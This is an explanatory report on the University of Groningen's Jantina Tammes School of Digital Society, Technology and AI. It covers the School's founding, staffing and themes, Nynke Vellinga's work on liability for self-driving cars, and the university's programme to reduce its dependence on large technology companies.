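# The University of Groningen's Jantina Tammes School of Digital Society, Technology and AI

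## What is the Jantina Tammes School, and why did Groningen set it up?

The Jantina Tammes School of Digital Society, Technology and AI (JTS) is an interdisciplinary centre at the University of Groningen. It is one of four Schools for Science and Society, networks that each take on one broad societal problem and draw their researchers from the whole university. According to the university's *Community* page, the School studies how people can develop and apply AI and other digital technologies in a human-centred way, and how digitisation and data collection affect citizens' daily lives. Its motto is "digital prosperity for all".

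The city and province of Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, founded the university in 1614. It is the second oldest in the country and has more than 30,000 students, according to *University of Groningen (Rijksuniversiteit Groningen)*, a profile on the European AI platform AI4Europe. It is also the only university in the northern Netherlands. *Making an impact together*, the university's institutional plan for 2026–2031, describes population decline and ageing in parts of the north, which affect employers and degree programmes that attract few students. A long-term programme called Nij Begun aims to repair the damage from gas extraction in Groningen and northern Drenthe and to strengthen the local economy.

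At Groningen, a school is a flexible network open to anyone interested, whereas elsewhere it is often a faculty with its own professors and degrees. Lawyers or roboticists who join the Jantina Tammes School keep their faculty posts, and students still take their degrees in the faculties. The School helps with work that faculties find hard to organise among themselves, such as joint grant applications, teaching across faculties, and contacts with companies and public bodies.

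### The reasoning behind the Schools

The four Schools originated in *Making Connections*, the University of Groningen's strategic plan for 2021–2026. The university argued that climate change, ageing societies and the digital revolution call for several disciplines at once, and that COVID-19, which broke out while the plan was being drafted, had shown this. Its argument put teaching first. Students would have to learn to work in teams with people from other fields and apply their knowledge to problems outside the university, so the study programmes had to change, and the Schools were where this would happen. The Schools would also be meeting places for research across the faculties.

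The same plan also describes a financial motive. Competition for research money was growing, and the university noted that research with societal relevance was particularly valuable for attracting funding. It saw the Schools as one way to develop such research, and told researchers they might get new money from or through outside partners.

The university also wanted the Schools to act as "knowledge brokers", sharing what researchers know with people in government, politics and business so that they can make better-informed decisions. It was less clear how much say those people would have in the Schools' work. According to *‘Schools’ to facilitate interdisciplinary research*, a report in the university newspaper UKrant, the contributions of societal partners would expressly determine the Schools' activities. Under the strategic plan, however, a community of interested academic staff from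 different faculties designs the research questions and the teaching, taking the demands of society into account.

Groningen already had a working model in the Aletta Jacobs School of Public Health, which works on healthy ageing with the university's medical centre and Hanze University of Applied Sciences. Campus Groningen announced its opening in *Aletta Jacobs School of Public Health to open on 15 March 2018*. The strategic plan added three more schools: the Wubbo Ockels School for energy and climate, the Rudolf Agricola School for governance and sustainable development, and the Jantina Tammes School. The rector, Cisca Wijmenga, told the University Council, the elected body that advises the board and must approve some of its plans, that the university was building on existing structures and could not roll out everything at once. In her view, the complicated part was improving on what the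 university already had, not bringing it together. The university's president, Jouke de Vries, asked the council to picture an innovation lab, a building where people could meet.

UKrant reported that the university would pay for the Schools from its central policy funds, so the faculties would not have to use their current budgets. This removed an obvious reason for a dean to object. It also made the Schools depend on the central budget, which mattered once the university had to cut spending.

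The University of Groningen wrote that it would evaluate the performance and direction of the themes in the Schools every five years, and could then adapt or end those themes. UKrant described a stricter arrangement, in which the Schools themselves would last five years and then make way for new ones if necessary.

### From plan to opening

In its strategic plan, the university was still only "considering" four Schools. The university's board took the Jantina Tammes School beyond the planning stage in the spring of 2022 by appointing Ming Cao as its academic director, as announced in the University of Groningen's *Lorenzo Squintani and Ming Cao Academic Directors of Schools* (2022). Cao is a professor of networks and robotics who studies autonomous robots, complex networks and multi-agent systems, in which many robots or programs act together. Lorenzo Squintani, a professor of energy law,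 took charge of the Wubbo Ockels School.

More than fifty researchers and other staff from all eleven faculties came to the School's first meeting on 23 June 2022, according to the University of Groningen's *Researchers pitch at inspiration meeting at Jantina Tammes school* (2022). Eleven of them had three minutes each to say what the School should do. They talked about robots, systems in which people and AI work together, social identity and public values, and new teaching, such as minors in data science. Several faculties already had their own data science and AI hubs, which were interested in building something university-wide around the School. The School therefore had existing work to connect from the start, much as the rector had told the council.

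At that point the university expected to launch the School officially in early 2023. The closest recorded event was on 22 June 2023, in the opening week of the House of Connections, a new university building on the Grote Markt in the city centre. According to the University of Groningen's *Jantina Tammes School pulls out all the stops* (2023), the School "kicked off" that day with three events: the launch of a project on data autonomy, an afternoon on self-driving vehicles, and a dinner with a prize for early-career researchers. The university did not use the words "official launch", but it officially opened two of the sister Schools that week, as reported in its *Wubbo Ockels School for Energy & Climate taking off at House of Connections* (2023) and announced in its *Official opening Agricola School June 21* (2023). It seems fair to treat 22 June 2023 as the School's public opening, some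 months later than planned.

The School's founding can therefore be dated to 2021, when it was planned, to 2022, when it got a director and the first meeting was held, or to 2023, when it opened. The university now uses 2022. When the board gave Cao a second term in September 2026, the University of Groningen's *Ming Cao reappointed as scientific director of the Jantina Tammes School* (2026) stated that Cao had led the School since its establishment in 2022.

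The first meeting was deliberately held on the birthday of Jantina Tammes, who was born on 23 June 1871. According to the university's report of the meeting, Tammes was the first female professor in Groningen and the first professor of genetics in the Netherlands. On its introductory page, the School makes the weaker claim that she was the "first female Dutch professor of genetics", and both can be true. Her link to a School about data and AI is that she pioneered statistical techniques, some of which are still important in data science. The university doesn't name any of these techniques in its report, so its case for naming the School after her is plausible but thin.

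### Who does the work

Under the 2021 plan, the Schools would in principle have no support staff of their own, and their governance would be decided later. But the University of Groningen's *Team* page for the Jantina Tammes School lists Cao as scientific director, Gerlof Lodewijk as operational director, and people for project development, external relations, education, communication, community management and office support, as well as a liaison with the university's computing centre. The page doesn't give working hours, so it doesn't show how much staff time the School has.

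Theme coordinators organise the academic side of the School. Each is an academic who spends part of the week on one theme and the rest in a faculty or service. The Aletta Jacobs School had a similar plan in 2018, when its director, Jochen Mierau, told Campus Groningen that each theme would get a "driving force" as its figurehead. In the Jantina Tammes School, the posts rotate. Tommaso Caselli, who works on language technology, coordinated AI and language from 2023 to 2025. Joëlle Swart, who studies news use, coordinated digital inclusion and literacy over the same years. George Azzopardi, a specialist in pattern recognition, was the first coordinator for applied AI, until January 2026. The University of Groningen now lists all three among its *JTS Scholars*.

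JTS Scholars are researchers, from postdoc to full professor, who commit to the School for three years, with a possible extension. The programme began on 1 January 2025. Candidates fill in a form, and the School's management team, which may consult the advisory board, selects some of them for an interview. The round that closed in November 2025 had five places. The expected commitment is about half a day a month and at least one joint activity a year, according to the University of Groningen's *JTS Scholar Programme* page. Scholars also act as ambassadors for the School in their daily work.

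In return, the School offers them publicity, contacts, support in organising an event, and help with interdisciplinary grant applications, including finding partners. The programme page mentions no salary, stipend or research budget. The commitment is light both for the School and for a professor with a full teaching load, and the programme favours people who were already active in the School.

The university wants a balanced spread of Scholars across its faculties. By late 2026 there were 24, from eight of the eleven faculties. Seven work in the Faculty of Arts, compared with four in Science and Engineering, four in Medical Sciences and two in Law. It is unusual for an AI network to include more humanities scholars than engineers, but this fits a School that lists "digital society" first in its name.

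### Money, staff and evaluation

The School offers small grants of its own to academics, other staff and PhD students for interdisciplinary activities that fit its aims. They can get up to 2,000 euros, or 4,000 in exceptional cases, according to the University of Groningen's *JTS Grassroots Grants*. Larger sums come from outside the School. A private donor pays for the M20 programme, which funds PhD positions across the university's four Schools. The programme funded four positions in total in a pilot round in 2022 and ten in 2023, with another ten planned for 2024, according to the University of Groningen's *Ten grants for interdisciplinary PhD research at UG Schools* (2024). The Ubbo Emmius Fund, which raises private money for the university, runs the programme.

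Neither a separate budget for the School nor the evaluation that the university announced in 2021 appears to be public, though the university's annual accounts may contain budget figures. When the board reappointed Cao, it called the School "a thriving community that connects all faculties" but gave no numbers.

The clearest sign of pressure is in the minutes of a meeting between the board and the trade unions, the University of Groningen's *Kort Verslag Lokaal Overleg 3 februari 2026* (2026). The board announced that it would merge the support staff of the four Schools and place them under the central University Services department. It wanted to work more efficiently and to keep the Schools, which are networks meant to connect people, from becoming isolated. It said there would be no forced redundancies and that a report would follow in June. The unions also asked for a clear account of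 the wider reform of the university's governance, because the emphasis seemed to shift between saving money and improving organisation. The board replied that it was working on one.

### The new plan and the AI Office

The institutional plan for 2026–2031 keeps all four Schools, but their themes may change. The University of Groningen expects to absorb an existing theme into its regular structure and set up a School for a new one, a gentler ending than being "discontinued", the term used in 2021. The passage doesn't cite an evaluation as the reason for keeping the current four. By February 2026, the Rudolf Agricola School had already taken on resilience and defence, and the circular economy had moved from there to the Wubbo Ockels School. The board wants the Jantina Tammes School to make closer use of the AI Factory, a supercomputer and centre of expertise due to open in Groningen.

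The plan also provides for an AI Office and an AI network. The university wrote that many students and staff already use AI tools, often with little support or training and sometimes without secure tools. The AI Office is meant to help them. According to the University of Groningen's *AI Office* page, it is the university's central point of contact for AI and offers an overview of the available tools, rules for using them safely, advice and workshops. The wider AI network around the office connects the School, the computing centre, the University Library and others, and divides tasks among them. It should reduce duplicate work and improve compliance with the law.

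The School's part in this is scientific. It brings together the faculties' expertise on AI, follows new developments and shares what it learns. A lawyer who wants to work with a computer scientist on how chatbots affect the courts would go to the School, while questions about which chatbot is safe to use in a course are for the AI Office. The division is not strict, since the AI Office also offers to help people find funding for AI projects, according to the University of Groningen's *Advice & Support* page, and publishes the School's interviews with its Scholars among its own news.

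The first proposal for the network met resistance in the University Council. In *Council speech on the AI Network*, Seri (2025), speaking for the council's Science Faction, accepted the need for central coordination but warned of new bureaucracy and a planned AI Council without real authority. Seri also warned that rules written with generative AI in mind would burden researchers who use other kinds of machine learning, and saw no clear plan for funding tools and infrastructure, which made up most of the cost. Seri asked the board to "make it count as actual work" by paying for the expertise of the School and other groups instead of leaving the faculties to absorb the cost.

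The board let the critics help rewrite the proposal. In February 2026 the same faction welcomed a shorter, seven-page version with regular evaluations and a larger role for the people the rules would affect. In its speech, *Consent on the AI Network proposal* (University of Groningen, 2026), the faction said the new text reflected nearly all its concerns. It did not mention whether the School's researchers will be paid for their part.

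## What does the School study about the ethics, law and governance of AI?

The School groups its research into themes, and the list has changed a good deal since 2023. In October of that year, the School introduced five theme coordinators, who would each spend one day a week on the work, according to the University of Groningen's *Jantina Tammes School introduces Theme Coordinators* (2023). The table below combines this first group, which the University's *Theme Coordinators* page still listed in April 2024, with the list the University published under the same title in April 2026.

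| Theme | First coordinator | Coordinator in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied AI | George Azzopardi | Michael Wilkinson |
| Digital literacy and inclusion | Joëlle Swart | Annamária Neag |
| Data autonomy, later digital sovereignty | Oskar Gstrein | Ronald Stolk |
| AI and language | Tommaso Caselli | theme no longer listed |
| Digital healthcare | Peter van Ooijen | theme no longer listed |
| Twin transition | not yet a theme | Michele Cucuzzella |
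| Autonomous systems | not yet a theme | Nynke Vellinga |

In October 2025 the University of Groningen listed six themes for the School. Cucuzzella had already started on the twin transition, which concerns digital technology and energy systems in the move to a sustainable society. Gstrein and Stolk shared a theme called digital sovereignty and data autonomy. The list still included language and healthcare, but half a year later both were gone and autonomous systems had been added.

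Healthcare remains as half of Vellinga's theme. Language is no longer a theme, although Janina Wildfeuer heads a School group on AI and multimodality, the way people combine words, images and other signals. The newer themes focus more on infrastructure and on machines that act in the physical world. The university says it added digital sovereignty because it depends on big technology companies at a time of geopolitical tension. It gives no reason for the other changes. Since the posts rotate, a theme may also come or go depending on who is willing to run it.

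Applied AI is the broadest theme and has the least to do with governance. It is meant to help researchers in fields from environmental science to economics use AI, through workshops, seminars and contacts with industry. Azzopardi's own work is more closely related to ethics. He co-founded ForensifAI, a university spin-off that develops tools for checking whether images are authentic, as a defence against deepfakes.

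### Autonomous systems in healthcare and mobility

An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Vellinga, a senior researcher at the Faculty of Law, wants to know how people can use such systems safely, how the systems change work, and who is liable when they cause damage.

The University of Groningen's *About Autonomous Systems and their Societal Impact* gives healthcare examples that include software that assesses X-rays to establish whether a patient needs treatment, and software that estimates the risk of infection. Such systems might eventually perform medical procedures. Safety depends partly on how doctors and nurses work with the software, which may also change their jobs. A radiologist who used to read every scan may end up checking a machine's reading and have to know when to overrule it. The theme also covers mobility, where companies and researchers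 are already testing autonomous cars, drones, trains and ships.

The School mainly pursues the theme through events that bring disciplines together. Vellinga told Posthuma (2025), in *Traffic law must be completely overhauled for self-driving cars*, that her first event as a Scholar would be a conference on autonomous transport and the law. About 500 people attended a sold-out congress on autonomous systems in Drachten in April 2026, according to the University of Groningen's *National Congress on Autonomous Systems 2026, a recap* (2026). Paris Avgeriou of the Faculty of Science and Engineering co-organised it. The speakers came largely from engineering and industry, including Airbus, NVIDIA and ASML, though the science track also covered the risks of using language models in engineering and how to explain the behaviour of a complete machine.

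### A self-driving car misses a red light

A hypothetical case from Vellinga's doctoral research shows how hard the liability question is. In *Juridische aspecten van het gebruik van autonome auto’s*, Vellinga (2020) considers a car that can complete any journey without human help. After delivery, the manufacturer sends it a faulty software update, and the car no longer recognises traffic lights properly. It then drives through a red light and injures a cyclist.

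Dutch traffic rules have to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which every moving vehicle must have a driver. Vellinga reviewed the documents of the working party that updates the convention, the legal literature, and German and Dutch case law, and concluded that a driver is a human who determines speed and direction by operating the controls. The user of a self-driving car, who only chooses the destination, doesn't meet this definition, and neither does the manufacturer or the software. The car therefore has no driver, and rules for drivers apply to nobody. For example, Vellinga explained to Vos (2024), in *Vehicles without a driver*, that a self-driving car is not legally required to give way to someone coming from the right, as a driver is.

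Calling the user the driver, on the grounds that the user presses a kind of start button, would require little change to the treaty. Vellinga objects that the user would then be responsible for dangerous overtaking that he or she cannot prevent. She would rather hold responsible whoever could influence the car's behaviour, usually the manufacturer.

She borrows a doctrine from Dutch criminal law for this. A court can attribute an act to a company if the company could determine whether the act took place and accepted it. Failing to take reasonable care counts as acceptance. If someone hacks the car, the same reasoning applies to the hacker. The treaty would only need to drop its definition of a driver.

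Shipping law offers another model. On Dutch inland waters, the rule on giving way applies to the ship, and the skipper is responsible for compliance. In 2020 Vellinga thought this approach was unsuitable for the short term because countries would have to amend many articles of the convention. In 2025 she suggested to Posthuma that a system based on the maritime world could be one way to revise the Dutch Road Traffic Act.

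Compensation for the cyclist follows separate rules. An owner who installed the update when asked has done nothing obviously wrong. Vellinga told Posthuma that the owner would be the one at fault if they had ignored a repair sent by the manufacturer or failed to check the car's sensors. Even a careful owner might have to pay, because the Dutch Civil Code can make the possessor of a defective object liable when the producer is not.

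Vellinga found two ways the manufacturer of a self-driving car could avoid liability under the European product liability rules of 1985. A producer was not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, and lawyers disagreed on whether software was a product at all. A manufacturer could therefore sell the car without its self-driving software, supply the software later, and argue that the car had been sound on delivery. Vellinga argued that this defence should fail for as long as the manufacturer can influence the car through updates.

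A producer can also avoid liability through the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Vellinga wanted countries to exclude this defence for self-driving cars. She reasoned that society as a whole benefits from the new technology, so a random victim should not bear the risk of developing it. The manufacturer can spread the cost over the price of its cars.

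She also discusses the RDW, the authority that approves vehicles in the Netherlands. In an ordinary car, the RDW approves the brakes and lights, and the driver decides how to use them. In a self-driving car, the driving behaviour is part of the machine, so the approval has to cover that too. The RDW might itself be liable if it approved a car for all weather although its own tests showed that the car failed in rain. Its approval can also affect the road authority, because once a car that relies on lane markings is allowed on a road, poor markings may make that road count as defective.

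### What the new European rules change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces the rules of 1985. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still govern cars already on the road. The Dutch bill to implement it was before parliament in September 2026, when the government answered MPs' questions in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026).

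The directive settles the dispute about software by treating it, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update under its control, or its failure to supply an update that the car needed to stay safe. Updates from another company also count as under the manufacturer's control if it agreed to them. On this point European law now matches what Vellinga argued for in 2020, though nothing in the government's reply suggests that her work was the reason.

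This improves the injured cyclist's position, because the manufacturer is liable for the update without the cyclist having to prove that anyone was careless. The cyclist still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. In special circumstances a court may presume the defect or the link, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

The right to compensation under these rules also lapses ten years after the car came onto the market, and an ordinary update does not restart that period. If the faulty update arrived in year eleven, the cyclist would have to prove fault or rely on a contract. This could become a serious gap if people keep self-driving cars for more than ten years.

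The directive lets member states drop the development-risk defence, but the Dutch government chose to keep it so that producers do not abandon new products for fear of defects they could not reasonably foresee. Vellinga takes the opposite position and thinks that manufacturers can carry the risk of such defects and still innovate.

Vellinga has also worked out how a compensation fund could avoid this problem for people physically or mentally injured by high-risk AI systems. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Providers would pay into the fund, or distributors would if the provider is outside the EU. Her models include the international fund for oil spills, which oil companies finance, and New Zealand's accident scheme. She concedes that the fund might weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, which economists would need to study. The Dutch government sees no reason to introduce a compensation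 scheme now, partly because of the burden on business. Vellinga mentioned a more modest option to Vos, which is to adapt compulsory motor insurance to cover damage from defective self-driving cars.

### Who is left out when services go online

The theme of digital literacy and inclusion starts from the fact that Dutch citizens increasingly have to go online to request rent benefit, renew an identity card or apply for unemployment benefit. People who can't do this risk losing access to things they are entitled to.

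Current help with digital skills often focuses on older people and people who read poorly. The University of Groningen argues that this is too narrow because young people and employees may also be unable to deal with digital media "critically, mindfully and actively". A teenager who is quick with a phone may still be unable to judge whether a message is reliable, and a basic computer course would not help much with that. Researchers also know too little about how people acquire digital skills and what stops them, so the School's working group connects researchers with schools, libraries, childcare organisations and small companies.

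Two Scholars study groups of this kind. Swart leads *News that matters*, an externally funded project with the college Noorderpoort and two local broadcasters on how young people in vocational education learn to deal with news. Esther Metting, who works at the Faculty of Medical Sciences, uses interviews, focus groups and observation to find out how digital healthcare works for its users, including those with limited digital skills. Both projects fit the theme, but they are research by members of the School rather than studies by the School itself.

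The School puts the number of people in the Netherlands without basic skills at 2.5 million, a figure the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, published in 2016. The School was still using it in April 2026, but a ten-year-old estimate is weak evidence of how many people struggle today. The School's wording, "basic (digital) skills", also leaves unclear whether the figure includes people whose main difficulty is reading or arithmetic.

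### AI in energy systems

Cucuzzella's theme includes the technical question of what AI should be allowed to control. AI uses a lot of energy, but it can also help to use energy more efficiently by predicting supply and demand. Cucuzzella thinks it is suitable for such predictions, which can be useful without being completely accurate, but unsuitable for controlling the energy system, because it is "not sufficiently robust for that".

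If a forecast of tomorrow's demand is somewhat wrong, the operator loses some efficiency and can correct for it, but a wrong command sent by software directly to the equipment can do damage before anyone steps in. Better average performance would not entirely resolve this concern, because a controller also has to behave acceptably in rare situations.

Cucuzzella nevertheless hopes for fully autonomous energy systems. This need not be a contradiction, since conventional control methods could run the system using AI forecasts, but he doesn't spell this out. He wants residents to keep the final say and set their own limits, because one person is comfortable at 19 degrees and another is cold. These are opinions from a short profile, not research findings, although he plans to turn the theme into an energy roadmap for the province.

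The School has published a comparable view on the courts. In an August 2026 opinion piece in the University of Groningen's *Headlines*, Benedikt Schmitz wrote that AI could save the judiciary time but must not take the judge's place.

### Research by the Scholars

Most of the research the School presents is its members' faculty work. Vellinga's dissertation, for example, dates from 2020, before the School existed. Her more recent publications, listed on the University of Groningen's *dr. N.E. (Nynke) Vellinga* page, extend the same questions to hospitals. One, a case study of radiology in prostate cancer, concerns the duties that the EU's AI Act and medical device rules impose once partly autonomous medical software is on the market. These duties matter because software that passed its tests may perform worse on a different group of patients.

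The School had a more direct part in *Forced to Quit*, which grew out of its Early Career Prize for 2024. In this project, Marília Gehrke, who studies journalism and gendered disinformation, uses crowdsourcing to map women in politics, journalism and activism who left public life because of violence. Crowdsourcing can reveal cases that no official register contains, but it can't show how common they are, because the results depend on who hears of the project and decides to contribute.

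Others work on the ethics of AI more directly. Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher, studies responsibility gaps, which arise when a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. Driverless cars raise a legal version of this problem. Bart Verheij, a professor of AI, uses ideas from law and the handling of evidence to design systems in which people and machines test each other's arguments. Mirjam Plantinga leads a laboratory on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI in healthcare in the northern Netherlands.

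By a rough count, two-thirds of the Scholars' profiles that the University of Groningen publishes describe research on the law, ethics, governance or social effects of digital technology. Nearly all of this research concerns systems that are in use or close to it. The remaining profiles mainly describe technical research, such as Bahar Haghighat's work on robot swarms. None of the profiles or the five themes focuses on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, for instance through people losing control of very capable systems.

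Two pieces of the School's work come close to the debate on catastrophic risk. In August 2026 the School published an article about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds large numbers of security flaws in operating systems, browsers and servers. Aline Klingenberg compared the situation to a physical world in which "you can no longer lock anything", and her colleague Evgeni Moyakine, a JTS Scholar, warned that people could misuse such a model. Vellinga's publications include a commentary on Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties of providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Of all the School's subjects, this is probably the closest to that debate.

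## Who should control a university's data and AI systems?

One of the School's themes began as a practical problem at the university. Groningen's staff and students use Google for email, calendars, documents and storage. The Dutch data protection authority warned that Google's email and cloud services did not comply with European privacy law, because institutions could not tell how and where Google processed students' data. Google then agreed to better privacy terms, and the board decided to keep using its services, according to UKrant's *Google will be phased out bit by bit*. Many employees would have preferred Microsoft 365. The university's Center for Information Technology (CIT) concluded that switching would take years, cost a great deal and leave the university just as dependent on big technology companies. Ronald Stolk, then director of the CIT, expected regaining control of the data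 to take five to ten years.

Stolk started the Data Autonomy project with Oskar Gstrein, who studies human dignity in the digital age, according to the University of Groningen's *Project Team* page. The project began at the CIT in 2022. Its first meeting, on 28 June, drew 25 academics, students, support staff and guests, according to the Jantina Tammes School's *The Future of Data Autonomy* (2022). They found that worries about dependence differed by role, so the project held more events to collect people's views. The School took over the project as one of its themes in October 2023, according to its *About Data Autonomy*, and Gstrein now holds a chair in data governance and digital autonomy.

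### What data autonomy means

The University of Groningen's *Data Autonomy Working Definition* defines data autonomy as the academic community's "effective capacity" to make "meaningful decisions" about who can access data, where the data flow, how people use them and how the university designs its "informational environment". The community should have enough of this capacity to pursue the university's mission freely, spread knowledge and protect the rights of students and employees.

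The capacity belongs to the community rather than to each individual. In a 2023 post on *A Roadmap to Data Autonomy*, the Jantina Tammes School's blog for the project, Oksana Kavatsyuk wrote that anyone who starts working or studying in Groningen automatically agrees to use Google's services. If the university replaced Google with its own servers, a new student would have just as little choice. The university could also use its own systems to profile students. Marit de Jong's post on the same blog opens with a professor who can predict by the eighth day of class, with 70 percent accuracy, whether a student will pass. The definition does not specify who decides when the board, a faculty and the students disagree.

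The word "effective" excludes freedom that the university has formally but cannot use in practice. The university can end its contract with Google, but that is of little use if no other system is ready. The decisions also affect more than privacy. Gstrein told Ploeger (2025), in *Our core values must be prioritized when making digital choices*, that the templates in Brightspace, the university's online learning system, influence how people teach. That concerns the informational environment even if nobody misuses any data.

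According to the University of Groningen's *Data Autonomy FAQ*, the definition still allows the university to store data elsewhere and use software that is not open source, as long as it knows what happens to the data. More sensitive data require more control, so interviews with patients need more protection than a lecture timetable. This flexibility makes the definition workable for a large university, but two people could accept it and still disagree about whether to keep using Google.

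Stolk's current theme is digital sovereignty, which the University of Groningen defines as control, direction and freedom of choice over the storage, security and processing of data, over AI algorithms and their underlying models, and over digital identity and access to applications. One of the university's examples is an AI tool for teaching that uses a faculty's own data.

Suppose a lecturer offers students a chatbot that uses the course readings to answer their questions. The university could keep the readings and the students' questions on its own servers but rent the model from a company and let students log in through Google. The company could then change the model mid-course, and a login problem could shut everyone out. If the university ran an openly available model itself, it could keep the same version until the exam, although it would still have no say in how the developer had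 trained it.

In *Institutions shifting away from big tech* (2026), Martin Paul Eve of Birkbeck, University of London, commented on Groningen's plans and was wary of the nationalist overtones of the word "sovereignty". The university's own programme uses the more neutral "digital autonomy".

### The case for less dependence

The university also depends on companies other than Google. Brightspace runs on Amazon's cloud, partly because it must handle all students logging in at once after the summer. Pure, the system for research publications, came from a small Danish company that now belongs to the publisher Elsevier. Most other Dutch universities rely mainly on Microsoft, according to the Institutions for Open Societies' *Towards a collective digital autonomy for Dutch universities*.

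Babette Knauer, the University Library's head of communications, said in *Universiteit wil in 2030 los van big tech*, an article in the regional newspaper Dagblad van het Noorden, that a supplier can raise its prices once a customer can no longer leave easily. A recent example at Groningen is the online survey program Qualtrics. The university is looking for alternatives because costs are rising and because a national assessment by SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, found 14 high privacy risks, according to the University of Groningen's *De Rijksuniversiteit Groningen onderzoekt alternatieven voor Qualtrics* (2026).

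Losing access would be more serious. Gstrein, Stolk and others raised this risk in the Jantina Tammes School's *Open letter to the Executive University Board* (2025), which more than 500 people supported. They warned that the American government could immediately stop teaching and research by cutting the transatlantic connections that the university's login depends on. They added that European servers offer no legal protection, because the US CLOUD Act can force American companies to hand over data stored abroad.

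The letter contains no example of Washington cutting off a university. In a closer precedent, Zoom shut down two academic conferences at American universities because of controversial speakers or topics (Gstrein, 2023, *What is Data Autonomy about, and why do we care?*). A technical failure can have the same effect as a political decision. After a worldwide Microsoft outage in November 2026, Van den Beukel's *Can universities still free themselves from the grip of Big Tech?* recalled law professor Natali Helberger's warning that the whole University of Amsterdam could go home if Microsoft went down. But a university's own servers can fail too.

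Gstrein argues that academic freedom requires scholars who are free to speak and an institution that can protect them and make unpopular choices. If two or three companies decide which functions their software offers and at what price, the institution loses some of that ability. The open letter's example is the AI now built into word processors, which affects how people write and teach whether or not the university wanted it.

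The second Trump administration made this more urgent. According to the University of Groningen's *Afscheid van Big Tech* (2026), Nolda Tipping-Griffioen, the CIT's current director, felt that the university had to protect its researchers after scientists received questionnaires about subjects such as gender and climate. The questionnaires show that a government was willing to put pressure on researchers, but not that it used cloud companies to do so.

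### What moving email would involve

The open letter asked the university to run its own mail server. If Groningen did this, Google could no longer close the university's email accounts or charge more for them. An American order to Google would no longer give access to the mailboxes, and the university could decide for itself whether an AI assistant may read messages. Google would still receive a copy of any email sent to a Gmail address. The university would also have to move its login system, or staff could still lose access to their email.

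In exchange, the university would need people to filter spam, install security updates, make backups and repair the server at night. It would have to transfer years of messages while everyone kept working. Staff would lose the easy links between Google's mail, calendar, storage and video calls, the "walled garden" that Gstrein described to Ploeger. A small team might also protect the mailboxes less well than Google does.

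Stolk had told UKrant that suppliers could agree to keep the data in the university's own data centres, or at least in Dutch ones, a compromise he called the best of both worlds. This would help with privacy agreements and let the university know better where its data are. It would offer much less protection against an American order if an American company still controlled the data, the risk that Stolk and his colleagues emphasised in 2025.

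### The 2030 goal and the roadmap

Ploeger reported that by October 2025 the university had committed to having full control by 2030 over who has access to its data, which systems process them and on what terms. Dagblad van het Noorden wrote that Groningen wanted to be the first Dutch university completely independent of the big American technology companies. The open letter had asked for a three-year goal, which would have meant 2028.

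Later descriptions are more modest. The programme that the board approved in June 2026 aims to "reduce" dependence, according to the University of Groningen's *UG sets course towards digital autonomy* (2026). In October, OOG Groningen's *RUG wil in 2030 minder afhankelijk zijn van Amerikaanse techbedrijven* (2026) described the aim as being able to choose suppliers, without excluding all big companies. This aim is more realistic, since Gstrein himself thinks that neither the university nor SURF can run everything. But it is also harder to check, because the university's public summary of the roadmap gives no target, such as the share of mailboxes or files it wants to move.

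The Alliance for Digital Autonomy (ADA), which includes academics, the CIT, the University Library and University Services, wrote the roadmap and works with the School. Knauer (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the effort was growing from the bottom up, and linked to a UKrant feature on how the university was cutting ties with big tech. The ADA held workshops with staff and partner organisations and chose academic freedom, independence and security as its principles. According to the University of Groningen's *What is the UG doing to promote digital autonomy?*, the ADA divided the work into policy, technology, procurement, communication and outside cooperation.

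The CIT carries out the programme, which Marijke Folgering has managed since August 2026. In 2026 and 2027 the CIT should identify the most critical dependencies and start pilots. In 2028 it is due to test alternatives and begin the first migrations. Digital autonomy should be standard in policy and daily work in 2029, and in 2030 the university will evaluate the programme and hand it over to its regular departments.

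### What the university had replaced by late 2026

The library has gone furthest. *The university has been around for much longer than Big Tech* (Posthuma, 2026) reports its changes, as described by Knauer and the library's director, Marjolein Nieboer. The table lists these changes alongside the university's plans for other services, which come mainly from the University of Groningen's *Terugblik tweede Digital Autonomy Fair* (2026).

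| Service | Alternative | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Library's posts on X | Mastodon | library has switched |
| Library's videos on YouTube | PeerTube | library has switched |
| File storage | Nextcloud, known in Groningen as Unishare | in development |
| Online collaboration | Nextcloud | pilot with SURF |
| Instant messaging | Matrix | pilot under consideration |
| Surveys in Qualtrics | not yet chosen | search under way |
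| Email at Google | not yet chosen | still in use |

The library also supports OpenAlex, an open alternative to the commercial literature database Web of Science. These are real changes, but the library can leave X without disrupting lectures, and the systems most people use every day have not changed.

Nextcloud matters most for the next stage. Folgering thinks it could replace much of Google's package, and the university has about ten years of experience with it, according to the University of Groningen's *Q&A met Marijke Folgering, programmamanager digitale autonomie* (2026). Other parts of the programme are moving slowly. The board announced a small "kick-start fund" for staff experiments in June, but in November its launch was still only a possible next step. An emergency plan for losing a supplier, covering access to email and backups of research data, was at the same stage. Since sudden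 loss of access is one of the main arguments for the programme, it is surprising that this plan was not one of the first things completed.

### Cost, habits and quality

Eve warned that many switches to free software fail because institutions expect it to need no technical support, and advised Groningen to pay for professional help. Nieboer expects spending to move from licences to staff. She told Posthuma that the board had set money aside for the coming years, but gave no amount. The university is cutting its budget at the same time.

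Universities could share the cost. Groningen works with others, including Utrecht, Nijmegen and Wageningen, according to *Data-integriteit, digitale afhankelijkheid en Big Tech*, a summary of an article in the engineering magazine De Ingenieur. Some universities are waiting because their finances are poor. Groningen's rector, Jacquelien Scherpen, sits on a national committee that is preparing a joint approach. But many current pilots in Dutch higher education depend on temporary subsidies, according to Techzine's *Dutch universities form committee for digital autonomy*.

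Nieboer thinks staff may have to accept software that is less pleasant to use, while Knauer finds the alternatives work perfectly well and are just different. According to the De Ingenieur summary, nothing yet matches the integration of Google's and Microsoft's systems, and the German and French universities that manage without them give up some functions. The summary's description seems fairer for now. Eve added that some services, such as plagiarism checks, need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which are hard for a group of universities to provide.

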